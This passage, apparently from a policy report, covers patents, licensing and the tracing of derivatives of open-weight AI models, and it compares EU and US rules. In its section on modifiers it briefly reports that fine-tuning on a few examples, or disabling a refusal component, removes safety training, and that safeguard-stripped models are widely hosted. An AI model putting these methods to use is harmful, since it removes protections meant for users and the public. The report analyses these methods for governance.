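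They expect the pressure to join to grow with membership, because companies outside the scheme would lose access to the shared models and data. The strength of this pressure depends on what those companies can get elsewhere. Suppose a company would earn 50 with the scheme's models and spend 10 on following the rules, leaving it with 40. It would join if the best outside model would earn it 20, but not if a free model without conditions would earn it 45. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss are available under Apache 2.0, so many companies today are probably closer to the second case.

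Others have proposed copyleft for safety without focusing on patents. *How to troll for good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an earlier proposal by Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak, *A Viral License for AI Safety*. Their proposed licence, modelled on the GPL, would require people who build on the software to accept safety duties and pass them on.

A company can avoid a copyright licence of this kind by writing its own version of the software. If the licence's duties apply only on distribution, as under the GPL, a company can also avoid them by not distributing the software. A patent on the training method would cover both cases, but its owner could enforce it only after finding out that the company was using the method.

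*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying copyleft at an earlier stage, so that the duties attached to open-source training data also cover the models trained on it. The proposal works only if developers need permission to train on the data. If US courts treat the training as fair use, developers can ignore the licence.

### Acquiring patents to block dangerous work

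People who discuss AI risk online have also suggested that a charity could apply for or buy patents on techniques that dangerous systems are likely to need, then refuse to license them.

Such a charity would make no products, so it would not have to fear a countersuit, but it would struggle to get an injunction under the *eBay* test. It might end up collecting royalties on a training run it had wanted to stop.

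The patent system also works too slowly for this purpose. Developers may have moved on to other techniques before the charity's patent is granted. In the meantime, anyone could learn the dangerous technique from the published application, including people in countries where the charity had no patent. Developers could train their models in those countries, or secretly at home.

Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, describes a US federal statute that lets the government use any patented invention without a licence if it pays reasonable compensation. The statute also protects contractors working with the government's authorisation. A patent owner who wanted to keep a technique out of military AI could therefore obtain compensation for its use in an American weapons programme but could not prevent that use.

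A commenter on *How to troll for good* argued that giant technology companies were "invincible", so trolls might destroy only start-ups. This overstates the point, since patent trolls regularly sue large companies and collect settlements. But a large company can afford to challenge a patent, redesign its system or move its training abroad, while a start-up might have to close. If the most dangerous models come from the largest developers, a patent campaign would do the most damage to companies whose models are less dangerous.

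### Who decides what is ethical

Ethical licensing lets private patent owners make decisions that usually belong to legislatures. A World Health Organization expert committee, whose reports Matthews and colleagues discuss, considered patent restrictions on genome editing efficient but "certainly not democratic".

The same power can block beneficial uses. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes linked to cancer and used them to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper testing, until the Supreme Court invalidated key claims in 2013. An AI developer could similarly shut out rivals with equally good safety filters by licensing an essential patent only to companies that used the developer's own filter.

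Matthews and colleagues suggest that an international organisation such as the WHO could draft the terms for patent owners to adopt. Ebrahim wants owners to set aside their private views and follow established principles of bioethics, along with the values of the legal system in countries where that system is religious. Neither proposal would force an owner to take part.

The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy proposes that the government decide when to restrict patents on gene editing, with help from an advisory committee, much as Congress controlled patents on atomic weapons in the 1940s. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* objects that the committee would face the same disagreements as a legislature, and that people would fight over who sat on it. The article accepts patent restrictions as a stopgap but warns that they could make legislation seem less urgent. The warning also applies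 to AI, since a government could cite companies' licence terms as a reason not to act.

### Where the comparison with gene editing breaks down

| | CRISPR | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the key patents | Two groups hold the original CRISPR-Cas9 patents | Many companies hold patents on different architectures and methods |
| Users | Research laboratories and companies, many with individually negotiated licences | Anyone with a suitable computer, usually under one standard licence |
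| Cost of copying | Each user needs a laboratory and skilled staff | Almost nothing |
| Visibility of use | Companies sell seeds and medicines openly, but experiments can stay private | Anyone can inspect a published derivative, but private use stays hidden |

A licence restriction is much more effective when patent ownership is concentrated. A company that needs permission from several owners must obey the strictest, while one that can choose between owners will go to the most lenient. CRISPR was closer to the first case. Older gene-editing tools existed, but CRISPR was cheaper and more accurate, and much of the work with it required a licence to the original patents. Even so, ownership became more fragmented as others patented further uses. The licensing company MPEG LA proposed a single pool of CRISPR patents and was interested in excluding some kinds of human genome editing, but few patent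 owners wanted to join.

AI is closer to the second situation. If the owner of a router patent insisted on safeguards, modifiers could start from a model without a router. A safety condition would bind nearly all modifiers only if it were attached to a patent on something nearly every model uses. Google's transformer patents come closest, but Google has already given Gemma 4 users unconditional permission under any of those patents that the model needs.

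The analogy is weakened further because models are easy to copy. If one laboratory ignores a ban on editing embryos, others who want to do so still need the equipment and the skill. But once one modifier posts a model with its safeguards removed, anyone can download it. A developer would therefore need almost every capable modifier to obey, whereas the Broad could rely on most of its licensees obeying.

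Developers who have already released weights under Apache 2.0 cannot now add conditions to the patent licence they gave. The Broad, by contrast, set its conditions before it licensed Monsanto and Editas. Selling the developers' patents to a body like CAITE's enforcer would not help, because the buyer of a patent must honour the licences the seller has granted. The enforcer could impose conditions on these models only through a patent that the developer never licensed, such as an outsider's older patent on routing, and it would first have to acquire that patent from an owner who may prefer to collect royalties.

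## Patent sharing among AI companies

Companies can avoid patent disputes by agreeing in advance to license their patents to one another. A royalty-free agreement of this kind is called a patent commons. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech launched one for AI, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), on 8 April 2026.

### What SAIL members license to one another

Each member of the patent commons lets the others use its patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to particular tasks, and on supporting software. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that the licence covers training. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and domain-specific implementations of foundation models. Members pay $25,000 a year but no royalties.

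The licence is worldwide and non-exclusive, and smaller companies can get a discount on the fee, according to the law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). A member cannot transfer the licence or sublicense it to others.

SAIL's five founders form its board, and the online marketplace eBay and the Canadian bank TD attend as observers. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma have also joined, bringing the total to nine companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had not joined at launch. In late May, *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) described SAIL as still seeking members.

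### How many patents this covers

Press reports have overstated what the members share. Scherer writes that they hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, and ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* also counts 33,000 patents. The launch statement from the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) says the number refers to patent families (sets of patents and applications that cover one invention in different countries) that the members have acquired or filed since 2019, and does not limit it to AI. On that wording, Genentech's drug patents count too. The patent firm Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* gives a different figure, more than 20,000 patents.

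The data company LexisNexis estimated for Scherer how many of the members' patents fall within the licence. Based on its figures, Meta and the smaller members together hold at most 7.8% of the qualifying patents.

| Member | Part of its own portfolio that qualifies | Its share of all qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | At most 7.8% |
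| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

If 4.3% of IBM's portfolio makes up 60.2% of the qualifying patents, IBM's whole portfolio is about 14 times as large as the qualifying set. The same calculation gives about 10.6 times for Microsoft. Together, the two portfolios are about 25 times as large as the qualifying set, so at most about 4% of all the members' patents qualify. Applying that share to the 33,000 families gives a rough estimate of 1,300. The true number could be higher, because these families are recent and companies have been patenting more AI inventions in recent years.

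On this estimate, Anthropic contributes about four patent families and receives permission to use more than a thousand. IBM contributes 200 times as many but gives up less than this suggests, because it can still charge everyone outside SAIL to use them and keeps full control of its patents on hardware and applications. These counts are also a poor measure of value, since one patent on a technique that every model needs could matter more than hundreds of others.

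### What a modifier gets

If the developer with the patented router and the modifier with the patented forecasting counter both join SAIL, neither can block the other, and both can sell the improved system without first agreeing on what the counter is worth. In exchange, the modifier must let IBM, Microsoft and every other member use the counter for free. A modifier with one valuable patent might earn more by staying outside and charging members to use it, but it would then need permission for any of their patents it uses.

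Most of those who modify open-weight models will not be SAIL members, and SAIL gives non-members no direct rights. Suppose a member publishes a model under Apache 2.0 that uses its own router and a method patented by IBM. SAIL lets the member use IBM's method, but the member cannot sublicense IBM's patents. A law firm that downloads the model therefore gets permission under the Apache licence to use the router, but not IBM's method. The firm would probably not find this out from the download page.

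The law firm could argue that the release exhausted IBM's patent rights in the firm's copy, since IBM had authorised the member to use the method. This argument depends on whether a download counts as a transfer and whether SAIL allows members to give models to outsiders. CMS says that members can "use and commercialise" the licensed inventions, but publishing a model for free does not clearly count as either.

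SAIL may make this problem more common. A developer without IBM's permission has a reason to design its model to avoid IBM's patents, which also protects everyone who later downloads the model. SAIL removes this reason for its members. IBM, Meta and Microsoft have all published open-weight models, so many people who modify models start from a member's weights.

People who use a non-member's model, such as Gemma 4 or Kimi K3, are in an even weaker position. Unless the developer has a separate licence from IBM, users cannot argue that the model's release exhausted IBM's patent rights, because IBM did not authorise it. IBM would gain little from suing a law firm over one model, but it would have more reason to sue a large hosting company.

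### Whether the licence covers a specialised model

The exclusion of domain-specific implementations matters most for fine-tuning. Suppose TD fine-tunes a model to detect fraud, and the model uses Microsoft's patented techniques. The exclusion could mean that TD gets no licence to Microsoft's patents on fraud detection but can still use its general patents on models. It could also mean that TD loses permission to use the general patents once it specialises the model.

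Published descriptions of the licence differ on what it excludes. Marks & Clerk writes that SAIL excludes application and hardware "IP", which suggests that coverage depends on the subject of the patent. Scherer writes that members have a licence as long as they limit their use to foundation models and enabling software, which suggests that coverage depends on the use. The first reading excludes less and makes more commercial sense, because a bank or a drug company has little reason to pay $25,000 a year for a licence that ends when it adapts a model to its own business.

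If Microsoft obtains its patent on low-rank adaptation, SAIL members could probably use the method to train a general-purpose model, since the licence includes training. Their right to use it to train a model on commercial leases would depend on how a court read the exclusion. Modifiers outside SAIL would need Microsoft's permission in both cases.

### The Open Invention Network

SAIL follows the example of the Open Invention Network (OIN), which companies including IBM, Philips and Sony set up in 2005 to protect the Linux operating system from patent suits. OIN's members license one another without royalties, as SAIL's do, but OIN defines the licensed field by publishing a list of software packages, called the Linux System. Members license any of their patents that cover those packages. The list had 5,181 packages as of January 2026, according to Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 FAQs*.

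A list makes it easier to tell what the licence covers, but someone has to keep it up to date. Open Invention Network (OIN) revises its list every 18 to 24 months. It left AI out of the 2024 update because it takes a measured approach to new technologies, according to its *OIN Community Members Gain Access to More Patents* (2024). Managing IP's *‘Wait and see’: Open Invention Network steers clear of AI* reported the same decision. The next update, in January 2026, added over 650 packages for uses such as networking, security and cars, and OIN now expects later updates to include AI. A list would suit AI software libraries better than models, because every fine-tuned model has new weights and OIN could not list them all.

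With the January update, Open Invention Network (2026) also introduced a new agreement, OIN 2.0, and began charging for membership. Companies that joined earlier keep the older coverage for free. Open Source Watch's *The Open Invention Network looks to the future* reports that lawsuits by patent trolls rose 20% in 2024 and that each costs $2 million to $4 million to fight.

| | SAIL | OIN 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
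| Members | Nine at launch | At least 129, with over 4,100 in OIN as a whole |
| Licensed field | Foundation models and supporting software | Listed software packages |
| Yearly fee | $25,000, less for smaller companies | Free below $10 million in revenue, rising to $24,000 above $500 million |
| Chinese members | None at launch | Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, among others |

A small modifier can therefore join OIN for free, even if it owns no patents. The largest companies pay about the same for either.

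### Leaving and suing

The licence in a patent commons would be worth little if a member could use everyone's patents for five years, leave, and then sue the others. Under the Open Invention Network's (OIN) *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, a member can limit its participation on 30 days' notice, but existing members keep their licence to the patents it already holds and to any it acquires in the following year. The departing member gets no licence to the others' new patents, and its licence to OIN's own patents then covers only products it was already selling.

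A member that sues another over the Linux System loses its licence to OIN's own patents on the day it sues. If the suit is instead over a product that does much the same job as the Linux System, the defendant can suspend the licence it gave the plaintiff until the suit ends. Members can sell their patents only if the buyer takes them subject to the agreement, so a patent troll that buys one cannot use it against other members over the Linux System.

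OIN 2.0 is less permanent than the earlier agreement in that a member no longer in good standing loses the new coverage.

The accounts of SAIL by Scherer, CMS and Marks & Clerk do not describe its rules on withdrawal or on lawsuits between members, although CMS notes that SAIL publishes its terms. A company considering joining should check whether it keeps its licence when another member leaves, and whether its own patents stay licensed if it leaves. A company can take years to recover the cost of a model, so a licence that ended when a rival left would offer limited protection.

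### Promises by individual companies

A company can also promise the public that it will not sue. OpenAI, which did not join SAIL, says on its website that it will use its patents only defensively. The promise covers anyone who does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help others to do so, or engage in activity that harms OpenAI or its users. People who modify models benefit without having to join a group or pay. Unlike the Apache licence on gpt-oss, the promise also covers people who use OpenAI's patented techniques in other models.

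The exception for harm is so broad that the promise is unreliable. A rival that takes OpenAI's customers harms the company in an ordinary sense, and OpenAI does not specify in the text whether that counts. Someone who removes a model's safeguards might also fall under the exception if the altered model harms OpenAI's users.

Google made a more precise promise in 2013, the Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge. Google listed particular patents, starting with ten on a method of processing large amounts of data, and promised not to sue people who use them in free or open-source software unless they sue first. Google also said the pledge would bind later owners of the patents. But the pledge protects someone who modifies a model only if Google has listed the relevant patent, and it may not cover a model whose licence restricts use, because such a model is not open source in the usual sense.

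US courts can hold a company to a promise of this kind even without a contract. In *Aukerman v. Chaides* (1992), the Federal Circuit explained that a patent owner cannot sue someone if its conduct misled that person into thinking it would not enforce the patent, and the person relied on that belief and would be harmed by the suit. A modifier would have to prove that it relied on the promise, so a record of having read it before starting work would help. A licensee under SAIL or Apache 2.0 does not have to prove reliance.

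### Fewer disputes or a closed club

Linda Biel, who manages SAIL for the patent firm Jamster Capital, told Scherer that every suit and warning letter costs money that companies could spend on innovation. The fee is tiny compared with the millions a patent dispute can cost. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, thinks membership could "snowball", because each new member adds patents that outsiders would have to license separately unless they join.

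SAIL cannot stop suits by outsiders, even though its launch statement lists trolls as a main threat. If a troll buys a member's patent, SAIL can prevent it from using the patent against the other members, provided the licence survives the sale. But most trolls get their patents elsewhere. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company has sued Anthropic over patents on attention, a central part of the transformer. Anthropic's SAIL membership gives it no defence to that suit. SAIL would likewise not have prevented FriendliAI from suing Hugging Face unless FriendliAI had chosen to join.

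The benefits therefore go mainly to companies that might otherwise have sued one another. Anthropic gains a great deal because it has few patents to threaten IBM or Microsoft with in return. A start-up with no patents would gain in the same way if it could afford the fee. Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology group OpenUK, considers the price a barrier and expects OIN to become the main patent network for AI eventually. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggests that some market leaders stay away because they see distinctive advantages in their own products and have less interest in common standards.

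Chinese developers, which make many of the most widely used open-weight models, may find it hard to join SAIL. Biel has not ruled them out, but told Scherer that SAIL does not want to admit "somebody who might have a history of not respecting IP rights". SAIL also bars companies on certain US government restricted lists. OIN, by contrast, already has large Chinese members. Open Invention Network's *ByteDance Joins OIN 2.0, Advancing Global Open Source Collaboration* (2026) announced the latest, ByteDance, in August.

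Chinese owners hold 74% of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Scherer cites. Many of these patents apply only in China, so they don't threaten SAIL's members in the United States. Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up a patent pool modelled on SAIL. If both pools existed, an American company that sold a model in China could face the Chinese pool's patents, and a Chinese company would face SAIL's patents in the United States. A modifier who combined models from both countries might need permission from both pools.

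### Safety conditions

No term that SAIL has announced, or that lawyers and reporters have described, requires members to test their models or keep safeguards in place. OIN's agreement has no such condition either. SAIL could in principle adopt one, since its board represents the owners of over 90% of the qualifying patents. But doing so would give companies another reason not to join while SAIL is still trying to grow.

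Sharing could improve safety in another way if SAIL treats safety filters as supporting software rather than as applications, because every member could then use the others' patented filters for free.

Free sharing can also weaken the incentive to invent. In 1955 American car makers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. The US government later sued, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing to develop better controls, and the case ended in 1969 with a settlement that prohibited such agreements. The government accused the car makers of agreeing to limit their research, and SAIL's members have made no such agreement. But they have less to gain from patenting a better safeguard if every other member can use it immediately. A company that wants the safeguard for its own models still has a reason to develop it.

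## Who controls a fine-tuned model in practice

Rights over a derivative model are hard to enforce if nobody can tell which model it came from or which licence applies. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, uploaders supply this information themselves, and much of it disappears as models pass from one person to the next.

### What happens to licences along the chain

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether models and data sets labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD actually come with the licence. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one user had "liked", plus the models these were derived from. They linked each model to the data sets its uploader listed and to software on GitHub that loads the model. This produced 124,278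 chains from a data set through a model to an application, and in 28,724 of them all three had a permissive label.

Software then searched the files in those chains for the full licence text and for a notice naming a copyright owner.

| | Data sets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Include the licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Name a copyright owner | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
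| Do both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

About 96% of the data sets and models lacked the licence text. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and data sets from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both the licence text and the notice. Different habits probably explain much of the gap between GitHub and Hugging Face. Programmers on GitHub usually add a licence file, while people uploading to Hugging Face usually just name a licence on the model's description page.

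Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, reuse may fall outside the licence. The risk seems small when the developer chose the licence label, because the developer would have trouble suing people who relied on it. The risk is greater when a modifier added the label, since a modifier cannot give away the developer's rights.

For the few models with both licence text and a notice, the audit also checked whether applications using them included the notice. It found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The missing notices probably overstate how often people break the licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 require people to pass on notices when they distribute copies, but many applications contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, so their developers distribute no weights. The sample is also unusual, because only the 7.1% of models on the site that list their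 training data could form a chain.

An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked for licence conflicts between models and GitHub projects. It found that among 362,424 links between a popular model and a GitHub project, 35.5% of the projects had a licence that conflicted with the model's. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, and the project had a permissive one. Choosing a different licence for the project would have resolved 86% of the conflicts.

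The result depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules of the EU's licensing tool, which do not cover the use restrictions in AI licences, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on their own code has not necessarily relicensed Llama, but someone who reads only the project's licence may not learn that Llama's restrictions apply to part of it.

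In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the parent models that uploaders declare to draw family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were compressed copies.

In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Modifiers most often replaced Google's older Gemma terms with Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though the Gemma terms require them to pass on the use restrictions. Some other changes are lawful, because many licences let modifiers choose their own terms for what they add. The study compared licence labels and did not check each pair for a breach.

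### Models that do not name their parent

Model family trees omit any derivative whose maker does not declare a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that an earlier survey had found that more than 60% of models there named no parent. Hugging Face does not verify the parents that uploaders name.

In the best-known dispute over a model's undisclosed origin, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in July 2025. The group measured how widely the weights in each layer were spread around their average, which gave each model a characteristic curve. The curves had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

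Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to make such checks routine. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full size is about 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 known base models. In a test on 15 models with documented origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives whose parent was among the candidates and made no false matches. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model by finding the proportions that best reproduce the merged weights. For one published merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

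A developer could use a tool like this to find derivatives of its model whose makers had dropped its name and licence. But the makers in the test were not trying to hide anything, and other researchers have deliberately defeated similar methods. These methods cannot detect distillation, because the student's weights do not come from the teacher's.

The tool also needs the weights, which a company running a derivative privately does not publish. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an existing test that needs only a model's answers. The test can indicate that two models are related, but not which came from the other. An earlier method can establish that, but it requires both models' weights.

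### The developer before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model, because it decides what the model learns. Constantin reports that Moonshot lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing cyberattack material from its training. That was still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

This kind of control affects everyone who downloads the weights, including people who ignore licences. But the removal had a modest effect, reducing the score's rise from one model to the next by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.5-point rise there would have been without it. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at hacking, and a developer cannot remove programming from the training data without ruining the product.

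Someone modifying a model can also restore the material that was filtered out. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Anyone with a collection of hacking examples can train it further on them. This takes more skill and data than removing a refusal, so the filtering should still stop some people.

Offering a model through its own service before publishing the weights gives a developer another chance to respond to misuse. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro this way in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Before then, it could watch how customers used the model and delay publication if it saw serious misuse.

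### The modifier

Whoever modifies an open-weight model after its release decides which safeguards stay in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Other researchers found that they could remove most refusals by disabling a small part of a model's internal machinery that largely determines whether it refuses a request.

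Many people have used these methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. By 11 November, the site also hosted a version of Kimi K3.1 advertised as unrestricted. Removing the model's refusals would not by itself restore the hacking material that Moonshot had left out.

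Modifiers can also reach more people than the original developer does. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4% went to lmstudio-community, a group that republishes other developers' models in compressed form. DeepSeek, the most downloaded of the original developers, had 9.6%. If a group like this drops a licence or warning, a large share of users will never see it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers.

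Anyone who modifies a model and publishes the result loses control of it, just as the original developer did. For example, someone else can remove carefully designed medical safeguards from the published version.

### The repository

A repository can delete a model, hide it from search results or require users to accept conditions before downloading it. It doesn't need a patent or copyright to do this, because uploaders agree to its rules. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives, so outsiders can see who complained and why.

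In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose maker had stripped its safeguards and marketed it for cyberattacks. The site prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code. But Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Other uploaders still offered models that they advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

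The policy is hard to apply because it concerns what a model is designed for. Removing a model's refusals does not prove that its maker intended it for attacks. The developer of one popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". A rule based on intent is also easier to evade, since an uploader can offer the same weights under a blander name.

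Hugging Face has also relied on someone else's licence terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing. The co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the separate software underlying it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Models that imitated President Biden singing stayed up. The removal did not go through a court, so the software's owner did not have to prove a breach and the uploader did not have a court's protection.

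Removing a model from one site does not stop users from sharing it on another. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitated real people after pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Stokel-Walker says that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the platform's moderation more important. The purchase also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Nvidia publishes its own models. A developer that owns a repository could enforce its own licences by deleting files, and could be stricter with derivatives of rival models.

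### The company that runs the model

Unlike a repository, a company that runs a model for others can screen each request and answer, identify its customers and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. It can also correct a mistake for everyone at once by replacing the model on its servers.

Some companies make little use of this power. Hugging Face distributes files, and its Spaces feature also lets people try models in the browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found almost no safeguards on Spaces. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cited the group's work in a July 2026 letter to the company. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on Spaces had readily turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude image. A filter would have worked whatever the models' licences, because requests to these tools passed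 through software that Hugging Face provided.

People who run models on their own computers avoid this control altogether. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can also rent a server elsewhere and load the same file.

Gomes therefore proposes moving some of the control into special computer chips, which could record training runs and limit the computing power available to unapproved ones. Gomes accepts that the plan raises civil liberties problems and that older chips are a problem too, since the plan would not cover those people already own. Removing refusals also takes so little computing power that a limit would have to be extremely low to prevent it.

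### The deployer

A deployer controls what a model can affect. A bank can decide which records its model reads, whether the model can move money, and whether an employee checks its answers. These limits work even if the bank knows nothing about the model's history. A model without access to the payment system cannot make a fraudulent payment, even if someone fine-tuned it to do so.

This control covers only the deployer's own uses, and possibly not all of them. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

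Deployers also depend on other people's records to learn which licences apply and which safeguards remain. These records get worse along the chain of derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the document that describes a model, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that indicates software generated them. A large deployer can demand better information from its supplier or run a parentage check before it adopts a model, but a small one will usually have to trust the download page.

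### EU duties after a modification

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Since August 2025, a provider has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

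A modifier can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original model. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold for a modifier is 9 × 10²³.

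| Modification | Tokens processed | Calculations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training away refusals with 100 short examples, five times over | 250,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 20 million times too small |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 commercial leases, three times over | 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | About 3,300 times too small |
| Further training on a huge body of new text | 5 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | Just reaches it |

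If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that threshold is one-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The lease project would still use less than one-hundredth of that.

Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications fall far below the computing-power threshold. The table supports this, since the rule is least likely to cover the person who removes a model's refusals. The threshold makes more sense as a way to decide who should write documentation. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on leases has changed little that a regulator would need documented again, and a modifier who does exceed the threshold generally has to document only the modification. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and a rule meant to protect safeguards would have to be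 based on what the modification did.

The original provider does not become responsible for everything that modifiers do. But if its model poses systemic risk, its assessment of the risks of releasing the weights should consider how easily safeguards can be removed.

Other EU rules depend on how people use the model. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to decide who gets credit can become the provider of a "high-risk" system under the AI Act, even if it used little computing power. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, can be liable as a manufacturer for injuries that a defect causes. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so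 it would not apply to many hobbyists who publish derivatives.

### US rules that cover derivatives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes any fine-tuning the developer later applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A covered developer must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model.

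The law does very little to regulate other people's modifications. A modifier becomes a covered developer only if it uses that much computing power itself, and the lease project in the table would use less than 1/300,000 of that amount. Chae and colleagues add that the law does not cover most open-weight models, because only a few closed models are known or expected to have passed the threshold.

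New York lawmakers treated distilled models differently. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered a smaller model trained on a very large model's answers if the computing power for this distillation cost more than $5 million. Ordinary fine-tuning did not trigger this provision. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law.

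SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that derivatives, including versions that others had fine-tuned with limited computing power, did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Critics argued that no developer could promise this for weights that anyone can change. The governor vetoed the bill, and a later California law left out the requirement. That law requires the developers it covers to disclose the risks of their own models but does not hold them responsible for derivatives made by others.

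### Model cards that pass duties to later users

Chae and colleagues propose using model cards and licences together to pass safety information and duties from each person who modifies a model to the next. They examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 85% named a licence, but only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

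They also report that 75% of the models had safety-related content, which is probably too high. They searched for keywords, and the list included ordinary words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "interact", so praise for a model's capabilities in its model card could count as safety-related content.

The proposed safety card would record which models a derivative came from, including any whose answers its maker used to train it. It would also describe the safety training and report how the model responded to harmful requests in tests. A notice to later modifiers would state that the test results apply only to that release. Anyone who fine-tuned, merged or distilled the model would have to test it again and update or replace the card. If fine-tuning a model on leases lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 91%, a bank choosing between the two versions could see the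 change.

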